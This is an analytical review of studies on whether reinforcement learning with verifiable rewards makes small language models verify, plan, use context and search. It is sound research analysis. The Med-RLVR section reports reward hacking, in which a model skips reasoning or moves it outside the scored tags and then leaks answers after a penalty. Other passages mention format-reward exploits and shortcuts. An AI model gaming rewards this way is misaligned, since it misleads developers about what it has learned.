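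Even healthy growth in response length may not reflect new behaviour. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and found that most of the growth came from incorrect responses, while correct ones stayed about the same length. This is roughly what the original GRPO objective should produce, because its length bias pushes wrong answers to become longer. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that the same bias favours shorter correct answers. Zeng and colleagues removed the source of this bias from their version of GRPO, so it can't explain the growth in their models.

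*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) tracked problems that a model already solved on every attempt at the start of training. GRPO gives every answer to such a problem an advantage of 0, yet the responses to these problems also grew longer. Updates from harder problems had apparently changed how the model wrote in general. If so, a model may start adding checks to easy problems even when checking them brings no reward.

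*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that longer responses were more likely to be wrong across six mathematics test sets, even when they finished well short of the length limit. Harder problems probably account for much of this, since they lead to both longer working and more mistakes.

Length also complicates the behaviour counts themselves. DeepSeek-Math-7B's average response grew from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200 within 80 steps. Suppose 10% of its original responses contained verification, and suppose training left the rate per token unchanged. With responses four times as long, the share would still rise to

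$$1 - (1 - 0.10)^4 = 34\%$$

This is a 3.4-fold increase, within the three- to fourfold rise that Zeng and colleagues report. The calculation is rough because it assumes that checks occur independently and uses lengths averaged over six test sets, while the behaviour counts come from OlympiadBench alone.

Zeng and colleagues instead suggest that changes in behaviour account for changes in length. This is plausible, since a model that works through four cases will write more than a model that works through one. But the same curves would appear if the model wrote more of everything.

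### Execution first, then planning

Counting behaviours at each checkpoint shows what changed but doesn't explain the order of the changes. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose that training has two overlapping phases. The model first becomes reliable at execution, meaning arithmetic, substitution and formatting. Once execution is no longer the main obstacle, most further improvement comes from trying a wider range of plans.

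To test this, they need to separate planning tokens from execution tokens. They do it with "strategic grams", which are short phrases such as "let's try a different approach" that steer a solution. A phrase of this kind should turn up in many different solutions, whereas a particular calculation should not. They build the list in three steps:

1. Collect every sequence of three to five tokens from a large set of successful solutions.
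2. Convert each sequence into a numerical representation of its meaning, and group sequences that mean roughly the same thing.
3. Count how many solutions contain each group, and keep the 20% of groups that appear in the most solutions.

Any token inside one of these phrases counts as planning, and every other token counts as execution.

The evidence for the first phase is that perplexity on execution tokens drops sharply early in training and then levels off. Perplexity falls as a model gives higher probability to the text. The evidence for the second phase is a rise in what Wang and colleagues call semantic entropy, which measures how varied the planning phrases are. If pᵢ is the share of all planning phrases that are of type i, then

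$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A model that used four types of planning phrase equally often would have an entropy of 2 bits. If one type made up 85% of its planning phrases and the other three made up 5% each, the entropy would be 0.85 bits. In the Qwen models, this entropy rose steadily alongside accuracy and response length. The variety of the execution steps that followed a given planning phrase stayed about the same.

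Four of the eight models that Wang and colleagues studied skipped the first phase or passed through it very quickly: Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a Llama-8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and two models that also process images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct and MiMo-VL-7B. None of these is a base model, so earlier training had presumably already made their execution reliable. The first phase may therefore be mostly a feature of zero RL. Llama-3.1-8B-Base went through the first phase but never started to vary its planning, and its accuracy stalled and eventually fell.

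The measurements behind the two-phase account are less precise than they first appear. The published list of strategic grams includes "so", "but", "since" and "now", which are very common in ordinary calculation. It also lists "let me verify", "let's double-check" and "let's check our work" separately. If the entropy calculation counts these as different types, a model's score could rise just because its wording varies. Wang and colleagues showed that the curve looks the same after they remove a random 30% of the list, but this doesn't test whether the remaining phrases mark planning.

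Falling perplexity is also a sign of confidence, which isn't the same as reliability. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort failed answers into planning errors and other errors, such as miscalculations. Planning errors fell more in every model, which fits the second phase. But in Qwen2.5-7B-Base the other errors didn't fall at all, which doesn't fit easily with a theory in which execution improves first. They suggest that better execution doesn't correct an answer whose plan is wrong.

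They also tested the idea by changing the training algorithm. Their variant of GRPO, HICRA, gives every planning token a bonus equal to 20% of the size of that answer's advantage. Concentrating on these tokens seems to help some models. Averaged over six mathematics tests, HICRA beat ordinary GRPO by 4.1 percentage points on Qwen3-4B-Base but by only 0.5 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

HICRA can't show that planning emerges without being rewarded, however, because its bonus rewards the use of the listed phrases. Suppose two answers out of eight are correct. Wang and colleagues subtract the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantage is +0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each incorrect one. Under GRPO, a phrase that appears once in every answer gets no net push, since 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0. Under HICRA, the phrase's advantages become +0.90 and −0.20, giving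 it a net push of +0.60 even though it is equally common in correct and incorrect answers.

Wang and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with Zeng and colleagues' counts. Verification and enumeration rose severalfold in Zeng and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B, while Wang and colleagues' Llama base model did not broaden its planning. Different training problems may explain some of this difference. For Qwen2.5-7B, Zeng and colleagues found little change and Wang and colleagues found a steady rise, but both can be true because a model that already checks its work in most responses can still start using a wider mix of planning phrases.

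### Questions and disagreement within a trace

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues look for patterns that neither of these studies counted. They suggest that reasoning models improve partly by producing something like a conversation between different points of view. To test whether this appears without being directly rewarded, they trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown for 250 steps with PPO. A correct answer earned 0.9, and correct use of the tags around the reasoning and the answer earned another 0.1.

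Every ten steps, the model attempted 1,024 puzzles that were not in its training set. Gemini 2.5 Pro then counted four conversational behaviours in each trace:

- **Question and answer:** the trace asks a question and then answers it.
- **Perspective shift:** the trace moves to a different idea or approach.
- **Conflict:** the trace disagrees with or corrects something it said earlier.
- **Reconciliation:** the trace combines conflicting views into one.

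Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Question-and-answer behaviour increased first, followed by conflict and perspective shifts. Perspective shifts peaked around step 160, then declined as the model began to reach answers with fewer changes of approach. Reconciliation barely rose. At step 40 the traces mostly listed calculations, but by step 120 they contained remarks such as "Again no luck" and "Maybe we can try using negative numbers".

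Kim and colleagues also tracked the behaviours Gandhi and colleagues had defined. Verification rose most, roughly in step with question-and-answer behaviour, and backtracking followed the trend in conflict. Subgoal setting and backward chaining rose modestly, then gradually declined.

The two sets of labels probably count many of the same sentences, which would help explain the parallel curves. The judge's examples of conflict include "Wait, that can't be right", which many raters would call verification. Its examples of question and answer include "Let's try X...? This gives us Y", which is how almost anyone would describe an attempt at a Countdown puzzle. The results support the claim that the model learned to try something, reject it and try again. They are much weaker evidence that the trace contains distinct voices, although the paper describes two "personas" by step 120.

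The judge agreed reasonably well with a human rater on the main behaviours, scoring 0.86 for conflict and 0.98 for verification, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lower for question and answer (0.63), subgoal setting (0.56) and backward chaining (0.58), so the modest changes in the last two are the least certain. All the behaviours were counted per trace, so longer traces could have raised the counts.

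The table below collects the changes in small models. "Mathematics" means GSM8K, MATH or similar problems.

| Behaviour | Model | Size (parameters) | Training task | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subgoal setting | Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5 and 1.5 billion | Mathematics | Up four to five times |
| Verification and enumeration | Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5 and 1.5 billion | Mathematics | Up noticeably |
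| Verification and enumeration | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 7 billion | Mathematics | Up three to four times |
| Verification and enumeration | Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | Mathematics | Up three to four times |
| All four labelled behaviours | Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | Mathematics | Little change from a high start |
| All four labelled behaviours | Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7 billion | Mathematics | Low throughout |
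| Variety of planning phrases | Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B | 4 and 7 billion | Mathematics | Up steadily |
| Variety of planning phrases | Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 8 billion | Mathematics | No sustained rise |
| Verification and backtracking | Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | Countdown | Up, verification most |
| Subgoal setting and backward chaining | Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | Countdown | Up modestly, then down |
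| Question and answer, and conflict | Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | Countdown | Up |
| Perspective shifts | Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | Countdown | Up until about step 160, then down |
| Reconciliation | Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | Countdown | Almost no change |

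## Do small models learn to use the information they are given?

A competition mathematics problem usually states only a few facts, nearly all of which matter, but a patient's history or a long report contains far more than a model needs to answer any one question. The model has to find the relevant facts and draw conclusions from them, which researchers call integrating context, or grounding.

A question from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions, shows what it involves. A woman who is 22 weeks pregnant has burning on urination, but no fever and no tenderness over the kidneys. The options are five antibiotics or none of them, and the correct answer is nitrofurantoin. A trace that uses the context well might contain these (invented) lines:

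| Part of the behaviour | Line in the trace |
| --- | --- |
| Locating the relevant facts | "What matters here is the pregnancy and the examination." |
| Restating them | "She is 22 weeks pregnant and has no fever." |
| Combining several | "Burning without fever or kidney tenderness suggests a bladder infection." |
| Ruling out answers | "She is pregnant, so doxycycline is out." |

The last line also depends on knowing that doxycycline can harm a fetus, which the question doesn't mention. A model could therefore get better at such questions by recalling more medicine, without reading any more carefully. This is plausible, because *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improves the recall of stored facts even without explicit reasoning. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) scored knowledge and reasoning separately in medical traces and found that reinforcement learning raised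 the knowledge score by an average of 12.4 points.

Questions about an invented story are a cleaner test, because the model can't have memorised the answers. A text that contradicts what the model learned earlier is cleaner still. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied such conflicts and found that training moves a model towards the evidence or towards its prior knowledge, whichever earns the reward, provided the model tries that option often enough to succeed. Whether RLVR teaches a model to read carefully therefore depends on whether the training questions reward using the text or recalling prior knowledge.

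### Medical questions and a 3-billion-parameter model

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Med-RLVR*, applied zero RL to Qwen2.5-3B using about 10,000 MedQA questions and PPO. A correct answer in the required format earned 1, a wrong answer earned 0, and a response without the right tags earned −1. They describe six stages of training:

| Stage | What the responses looked like |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Short and unstructured, without the required tags |
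| 2 | Correct tags, but very wordy |
| 3 | Correct tags and concise reasoning |
| 4 | The answer stated at once, with little or no reasoning |
| 5 | Step-by-step reasoning before the opening tag, with only the answer inside |
| 6 | Brief reasoning back inside the tags, though some responses still gave the answer at once |

Zhang and colleagues call the behaviour in stages 4 and 5 reward hacking, meaning that the model earned the reward without doing what the researchers wanted. But the reward didn't require reasoning, so a model that answered just as well without it earned the same reward. Multiple choice probably makes this behaviour more likely, because a guess among five options is right 20% of the time, while a guess at the answer to an open-ended mathematics problem is almost never right. When the researchers penalised early answers, the model gave the answer away in other wordings.

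Two of their example traces, from stages 3 and 6, answer the same question. A man with hypertension and asthma has acute chest pain, and the model must choose a drug to add to aspirin. Both traces correctly pick clopidogrel. The stage 3 trace also rejects the other four drugs one by one, but always for the same reason, that the drug is "not the best choice for this patient". It never mentions the asthma, which is the obvious reason to avoid propranolol, a beta-blocker, and it even recommends beta-blockers a few sentences earlier. The stage 6 trace doesn't discuss the alternatives. Two traces can't establish a trend, but they give little sign that the model was learning to use the patient's details.

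In the main accuracy results, the trained model roughly matched an SFT baseline on MedQA and beat it by about 8 percentage points on 818 health questions from another test, MMLU-Pro. But the researchers had trained the baseline only on questions and answers, so it couldn't write out reasoning before answering. The 8-point gain may therefore come from writing out reasoning, regardless of how the model learned to do it. The base model could already do this to some extent. In the stage 1 example, it interprets the patient's laboratory results before choosing an answer, and Zhang and colleagues agree that Qwen base models can reason before training. They saw no self-checking at any stage.

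Other medical studies report larger gains with similar gaps in the evidence. In *Beyond Distillation* (2025), Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gained 11.55 points on MedQA after training with an answer-only reward, and in one example trace the model links a child's symptoms to a diagnosis of croup. In *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 9.74% to 41.26% on tasks based on patient records. Because the model started below 10%, much of its gain could have come from simpler improvements, such as following the answer format.

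### Rewarding the behaviour directly

Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) measured how traces used evidence in *CEDAR-GRPO*. They trained models on abductive reasoning, or inferring the explanation that best fits a set of observations. Their trace analysis covers DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to write long traces by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so this was not zero RL.

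The researchers trained this model in two ways. One rewarded only correct answers. The other, CEDAR-GRPO, rewarded correct answers, evidence coverage and directionality equally. Coverage is the share of the observed details that the trace accounts for. Directionality is high when the trace goes from the evidence to an explanation, and low when it starts from an assumed explanation and works back. A judge model scored coverage and directionality during training. The table gives average scores over ten held-out test sets.

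| Behaviour | Rewarded in CEDAR-GRPO? | Before training | Answer-only reward | CEDAR-GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence coverage | Yes | 33.1% | 39.1% | 52.9% |
| Directionality (0 to 1) | Yes | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Eliminating rival explanations | No | 0.79 | 0.97 | 1.29 |
| Backtracking | No | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| Exploring several explanations | No | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.53 |
| Considering how likely an explanation is in general | No | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
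| Marking uncertainty | No | 0.87 | 0.92 | 1.37 |

The rise in coverage to 52.9% shows that the reward worked, but it isn't evidence of emergence because the researchers rewarded the model for coverage. The answer-only column is the relevant one for emergence, and its changes are much smaller. Coverage rose by 6 points, elimination of rivals by 23% and backtracking by 35%, while directionality fell and the model explored slightly fewer explanations.

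Under CEDAR-GRPO, elimination rose by 63% and backtracking by 58%, although neither was part of the reward. Salimi and colleagues treat this as transfer from the rewarded behaviours. But a behaviour can be absent from the reward formula and still earn reward indirectly. In one of their examples, Brad gazes into a fountain and walks away whistling, and the model must decide whether he wished on a shooting star or with a penny. The CEDAR-GRPO trace rejects the star because Brad would have had to look up, whereas he was looking into the fountain. That step accounts for an observation and eliminates a rival at once, so a reward for coverage partly pays for elimination too. (The answer-only model chose the star and invented a reflection of it in the water.)

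A judge model also produced the final scores. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that this is somewhat circular, since training had already optimised the traces for similar judgements. They recommend human evaluation.

The largest accuracy gain came on murder mysteries, where the clues are all in the story. The model scored 26.4% before training, 56.4% after answer-only training and 57.2% after CEDAR-GRPO. But these mysteries normally offer two suspects, so guessing would score about 50%. The untrained model probably often failed to give a usable answer, and most of the gain may come from fixing that.

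### Finding the right passage in a long document

To measure how well a model locates relevant information, Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, split each document into numbered chunks and had the model list the chunks it needed before answering. A program, rather than a judge, compared the list with the relevant chunks. When GRPO rewarded only the answer, the share of relevant chunks that the model found soon stopped rising.

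Their explanation is that finding one relevant passage often earns nothing unless the model finds the others too. They prove that the learning signal for selecting passage j is at most

$$p_j(1 - p_j) \times \delta_j \times P(\text{the model has selected the other passages that make } j \text{ useful})$$

where p_j is the probability that the model selects passage j, and δ_j is the most that adding it can raise the expected reward. Suppose a question needs four passages, the model selects each with probability 0.3, and only all four together lead to a correct answer worth 1 point. The signal for any one passage is then 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3³ = 0.006. Paying 1 point for each relevant passage would add a signal of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is 37 times larger.

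One study rewarded models for listing the right chunks of the input as well as for answering correctly. On RULER-QA, a test of questions about long inputs, Qwen2.5-7B-1M scored 65.0% before training, 66.9% with the answer-only reward and 78.7% with both rewards. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.8%, 67.8% and 80.3% under the same conditions. Small models can learn to find relevant passages, but most of the improvement here came from rewarding them for listing the right chunks.

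Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) achieved much larger gains with an answer-only reward in *LoongRL*. On five sets of questions about long documents, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 48.9% before training and 66.2% after training on a mixture that included ordinary multi-document questions. Replacing some of those questions with harder puzzles, called KeyChain, raised the average after training to 72.4%. A KeyChain puzzle hides the real question in the documents. To find it, the model has to follow a chain of random identifiers, each pointing to the next, while other chains lead to decoy questions.

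After KeyChain training, the model's traces showed it making a plan, retrieving facts for each step, reasoning about them and rechecking them when uncertain. Without KeyChain, the model mixed retrieval and reasoning, often with no plan. This would be a good example of emergent context integration, since the reward depended only on the answer. However, Wang, Zhang and colleagues support this with example traces and accuracy scores, and don't report how often the behaviour occurred.

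The choice of questions may explain why the two studies disagree. Three of the five LoongRL test sets come from the same collections as its training questions. On the other two, training without KeyChain raised scores by 8.5 points each, still more than the answer-only gains in *LongRLVR*. The LoongRL team also discarded questions that a 32-billion-parameter model always or never answered correctly. This probably left more groups with both right and wrong answers, which GRPO needs. Chen, Shieh and Bing removed easy questions but kept very hard ones.

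In *QwenLong-L1*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured grounding in larger models during training. They trained distilled models with 14 and 32 billion parameters on document questions and used a judge model to count grounding, which they define as recalling information from the text to support later reasoning. Grounding was the most frequent of the four behaviours they tracked, ahead of subgoal setting, backtracking and verification. All four became more frequent during reinforcement learning, and accuracy also rose.

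Their definition of grounding is fairly loose. In their example, "Let me look through the provided text to find...", the model announces a search without using any fact, so the sentence wouldn't count under a stricter rule that requires a conclusion. Using the wrong facts would also count as grounding. Before this training, for example, the 14-billion-parameter model used an irrelevant detail about payment dates in a question about the cost of a loan and got the interest wrong. Wan and colleagues also found that SFT raised the counts without a matching improvement in accuracy.

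### Searching with 0.8 billion parameters

A search agent has to find its own context. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained Qwen3.5-0.8B to search Wikipedia while answering questions that need two to four linked facts. For example, to say where a film's director was born, the model must first find out who directed the film and then search for that person. Qwen had already trained this model further after pretraining, so it was not a base model.

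In the best run, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 9.2% to 35.2% across seven test sets, six of which were not used in training. Over the first 180 steps, runs that gave partial credit for overlapping words reached about 30.6% on average, compared with 27.1% for runs that rewarded only exact matches. Jayadas and colleagues suspect that exact matches were too rare for GRPO to learn from. Early in training, fewer than 5% of answers matched exactly. At that rate, a group of five answers would contain no match nearly 80% of the time, even if all questions were equally hard.

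Part of the gain came from learning to finish within the limit of 8,192 tokens. A response that reached the limit usually had no answer and received no reward. In the best run, the average number of searches fell from 6.6 to 3.4, and the number of tokens fell by almost half. The model could have been reading the results better or just stopping sooner.

The closest measure of grounding is the share of answer words that also appear in the retrieved passages. It was 83.0% in one trained model and 88.5% in another that also received a small reward for correct formatting. Both models were trained, so these figures can't show whether training increased grounding. Words can also match by coincidence when the model recalled the answer from memory. In the failures the researchers read, the main problem was identifying the linking fact, such as the director in the example above. The model may have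 become much better at searching while remaining weak at combining what it found.

*Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (2025) identifies four useful search behaviours, including verifying information and judging the authority of a source. It uses supervised fine-tuning to teach them before reinforcement learning starts, rather than relying on them to emerge.

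### Rules about who saw what

Theory-of-mind questions test whether a model can track what different people know. In one story, Noah leaves a patio while a sweater is in a bucket, and Hannah then moves the sweater to the pantry. The story contains everything the model needs to work out that Noah will look for the sweater in the bucket, because he didn't see Hannah move it.

In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) trained models to write one if–then rule before answering. They first taught the format with a short round of SFT, then used GRPO. A correct answer earned 2 points and a valid format earned 0.5, with equal penalties for failure. The format check required little more than the word "if" followed by some text, so models could earn the format reward whether or not the rule made sense.

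Rule-writing seemed to help even the smallest models. Compared with GRPO on free-form reasoning, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B on three of four benchmarks and of Qwen2.5-1.5B on all four. But Oh and colleagues found that small models often left out the character's point of view even when their answers were right. For the sweater story, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote "If Noah enters the patio, he will enter the bucket" and still answered correctly.

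They also measured GPT-4o-mini's accuracy when it was given the rules. Rules from models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer lowered its accuracy. Rules from larger models raised it, except those from the 3-billion-parameter model on one benchmark. This is a useful test of the rules' content because it needs no judge, and another model should be able to use a rule that captures who saw what.

The small models' own gains probably came more from the SFT round than from the rules. Without that round, rule-writing was slightly worse on average than free-form reasoning for both Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

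In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025), giving GPT-4o-mini whole traces from a 3-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy from 30.5% to 76.2%. Much of that gain came from being told the answer, since accuracy was only 55.8% when the traces' conclusions were removed. In another case, a model of 3 billion parameters or fewer nearly doubled its accuracy while its responses became 88.4% shorter, possibly because it had found a shortcut. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) shows that shortcuts alone can give up to 99% accuracy on some theory-of-mind tasks.

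### Compared with verification and subgoal setting

The evidence that small models learn to integrate context without being rewarded for it is much weaker than the evidence for verification or subgoal setting, which became several times as common in some of Zeng and colleagues' small base models.

*CEDAR-GRPO* and *LongRLVR* are the two papers that directly measure context integration under an answer-only reward. *CEDAR-GRPO* reports a 6-point rise in evidence coverage, while *LongRLVR* reports that the ability to find relevant chunks plateaued early. Neither study started from a base model, so neither can show the effect of zero RL, which is applied directly to a base model.

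The comparison is slightly biased against context integration, because coverage that starts at 33% can at most triple. The large accuracy gains in *LoongRL* also suggest that answer-only training can improve how a 7-billion-parameter model uses documents, at least when the questions are hard enough to require it. Researchers could check this fairly easily by counting instances of context integration in traces from before and after that training, and by changing a fact in each document to see whether the answer changes.

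## Why do some small models gain these behaviours and others not?

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.1 are similar in size, and Zeng and colleagues trained them on the same easy problems with the same simple prompt. Verification and enumeration became three to four times as common in Llama but stayed rare in Mistral. Unless this was chance, something about the base models must explain the difference.

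### Two models on the same game

Gandhi and colleagues investigated this difference by training two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown in the same way. Each model trained for 250 steps of PPO, with four traces per puzzle and up to 1,024 tokens per trace. A correct answer earned 1 point, and correct formatting a bonus of 0.1.

Qwen and Llama started with similarly low scores, so starting accuracy can't explain why Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy began to climb.

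Before training, Qwen showed substantially more verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining than Llama. It also showed more of all four than Llama-3.1-70B, a model 23 times its size, which seldom backtracked. (The paper gives these rates only in a chart.) During training, verification and backtracking rose in Qwen as its accuracy improved, while Llama showed little of any of the four behaviours throughout.

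This is only a correlation across two models, which also differ in pretraining data, design and much else. Gandhi and colleagues tested whether the behaviours themselves mattered by giving them to Llama and repeating the reinforcement learning.

### Giving Llama the behaviours first

They did this with a short round of SFT, which they call priming. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, wrote traces for 1,200 Countdown puzzles, with instructions to use certain behaviours and avoid the others. Of the five sets of traces, one used only backtracking, three paired backtracking with one other behaviour, and one used all four. Before PPO, Llama made five training passes over 1,000 traces from one set.

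The researchers also prepared several controls, each of which tests a different explanation for any improvement:

| What Llama trained on before reinforcement learning | Result afterwards | Explanation it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing extra | About 30% | None (the baseline) |
| Traces with all four behaviours | Matched or exceeded Qwen | A 3-billion-parameter Llama can't learn the game |
| Empty traces | About 30–35% | Any fine-tuning on Countdown would help |
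| Placeholder tokens, as long as the real traces | About 30–35% | Writing more is enough |
| Traces with all four behaviours but wrong answers | Same as with correct answers | Llama copied Claude's solutions |
| Mathematical text rich in the behaviours | Comparable to Qwen | The effect depends on Countdown examples |
| Mathematical text with few of the behaviours | Limited improvement | More mathematical text is enough |

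The wrong-answer result, the most surprising one, shows that Llama didn't need correct solutions, but it may still have needed examples of competent search. A trace that ends in a wrong answer can still contain many correct sums, each compared with the target and dropped if it misses. A harder test would keep the wording of the checks but make the checks false.

The placeholder control fits with the evidence that longer responses don't imply better reasoning. Gandhi and colleagues also trained Qwen on empty traces, and it then stopped using the behaviours during reinforcement learning. This is the closest they came to removing the behaviours from a model that already had them, but it removed more than the behaviours, because empty traces teach a model to skip reasoning altogether.

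For the last two rows, they used Qwen2.5-32B to look for the behaviours in 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text. Backtracking and verification were infrequent even there. They selected documents with and without the behaviours, and had Qwen2.5-32B rewrite each one as a question, some thinking and an answer. Both sets had the same format and 8.3 million tokens each, so the contrast between them is good evidence that the behaviours mattered.

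It is weaker evidence that filtering existing web pages would be enough. The paper describes the rewriting as preserving whatever behaviours each document had, but according to its appendix, the instructions for the enriched set explicitly asked for the target behaviours. Some of these behaviours may therefore have come from Qwen2.5-32B, in which case Llama was partly imitating a larger Qwen model.

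After Llama was primed with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning increased its backtracking and verification but reduced its subgoal setting and backward chaining. Yet subgoal setting and backward chaining each persisted when Llama had been primed with only that behaviour and backtracking. Perhaps verification and backtracking were enough to solve most puzzles, so the other two behaviours added little once a model had both. Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks to favour other behaviours.

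### The same gap on mathematics problems

The gap between the two models on Countdown, which needs almost no mathematical knowledge, also appears on ordinary mathematics. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained the same two base models with GRPO on about 8,000 competition problems. Qwen improved substantially on every type of test, while Llama barely improved, and got worse on GSM8K.

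Llama's responses typically opened with a boxed answer and then repeated themselves until they reached the 4,096-token limit. Reasoning that comes after the answer cannot improve it, so the reward had nothing useful to reinforce.

The problems in *OctoThinker* were also hard for its Llama model. They came from MATH levels 3 to 5. Zeng and colleagues used that set for Qwen2.5-7B but gave Llama-3.1-8B easier problems. The Llama model in *OctoThinker* may have failed partly because its problems were too hard for it.

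*OctoThinker* remedied this with mid-training, further training on selected text between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Llama gained much more from reinforcement learning after mid-training on 20 billion tokens from one high-quality collection of mathematical web pages. With another collection, FineMath-4plus, the gains were marginal and responses still ran to the length limit. When long worked solutions, which may include reflection and backtracking, made up a tenth of the mixture, scores rose further but reinforcement learning became unstable. After 220 billion tokens of mid-training, the Llama models roughly matched Qwen2.5 models of the same size.

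Gandhi and colleagues closed the gap on Countdown with 8.3 million tokens, less than a two-thousandth of even the 20-billion-token runs. The two studies had different aims, and neither looked for the smallest amount that would work. Still, I would guess that much of the difference comes from knowledge, because a model must know geometry to check a step in a geometry problem, while it can learn to search for sums from a few examples. Wang, Zhou and colleagues didn't count behaviours, so their results can't separate the effect of behaviours from that of knowledge.

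### Rewards and problems that block learning

A poorly designed reward can keep even a suitable base model from improving. In a separate test, Zeng and colleagues modified their usual reward so that any response without a boxed final answer scored −1. Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B could follow the format from the start, but later in training its accuracy fell and its responses became much shorter.

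Such a penalty can favour wrong answers over correct ones. Suppose that, of eight answers, two are correct but unboxed, two are wrong but boxed, and four are wrong and unboxed. The boxed answers score 0 and the other six score −1. The mean is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so GRPO gives the boxed wrong answers an advantage of +1.73 and the correct answers −0.58. If a correct answer contains a check, the model becomes less likely to check.

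Format rewards can also help. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a 104-billion-parameter model, far above the small range, and found that a loose format rule let it add endless garbled text after its answer. A stricter rule, which required the response to stop properly, fixed this. Unlike the penalty above, this rule addressed a problem that wasted most of the response.

Problem difficulty matters at least as much. Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of about 8,000 problems each: easy (GSM8K and MATH level 1), medium (MATH levels 1–4) and hard (MATH levels 3–5). Mistral did worse as the problems got harder, while Qwen did worse as they got easier. On the hard set, Mistral's responses grew longer with no gain in accuracy, and on the easy set, Qwen's responses shrank.

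A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong or all right, which probably explains much of this pattern. The table shows estimates of how often a group of eight would be all wrong or all right, based on each base model's accuracy on two test sets.

| Base model | Test set | Accuracy before training | Groups all wrong | Groups all right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
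| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | GSM8K | 21.2% | 15% | Almost 0% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | MATH | 4.2% | 71% | Almost 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 88.2% | Almost 0% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 64.6% | Almost 0% | 3% |

The estimates are calculated as if every problem in a test set were equally hard. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the true shares of wasted groups would be higher. The MATH figures also cover all five difficulty levels, and Mistral would do even worse on levels 3 to 5 alone.

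Dang and Ngo (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, saw something similar in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, though they didn't count behaviours. When the model was trained on hard problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens, its score on the AMC 2023 competition rose from 63% to 70% within 100 steps, then fell below 60% after step 200. With some easier problems added and a slightly lower limit, the score reached 80% before it also declined. The test has only 40 problems, so the two peaks differ by four problems.

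### Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

Priming helped Llama in Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, but conventional SFT can hinder a model. Zeng and colleagues tested this only on Mistral-Small-24B, which is larger than the small models covered here. They fine-tuned it on about 15,000 short, high-quality solutions to mathematics problems before reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned models started reinforcement learning well ahead of the base model but finished behind it. With 100 steps of SFT, enumeration, verification and backtracking peaked at lower levels than in the run without SFT. With 500 steps of SFT, enumeration and verification declined late in reinforcement learning.

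General instruction data, which isn't specifically about mathematics, also did harm:

| SFT steps before reinforcement learning | Best average accuracy afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 49.6% |
| 10 | 48.2% |
| 20 | 44.6% |
| 200 | 38.9% |
| 1,000 | 34.4% |
| 4,000 | 34.0% |

Each step used 512 examples, so ten steps covered about 5,000. Llama saw about the same number during priming, counting repeats, so the amount of SFT can't explain the different results. The content of the examples is a more likely reason. Claude's traces were full of backtracking, while a short, clean solution shows a model how to go straight to the answer. The two experiments also used different models and tasks, so this explanation needs a direct test in a small model.

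The starting model probably matters too. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) reports that extra supervised training before reinforcement learning lowered the scores of Qwen3-8B-Base, even when reasoning had been added to the training text. Learning to imitate other text can do more harm to a model that already reasons fairly well.

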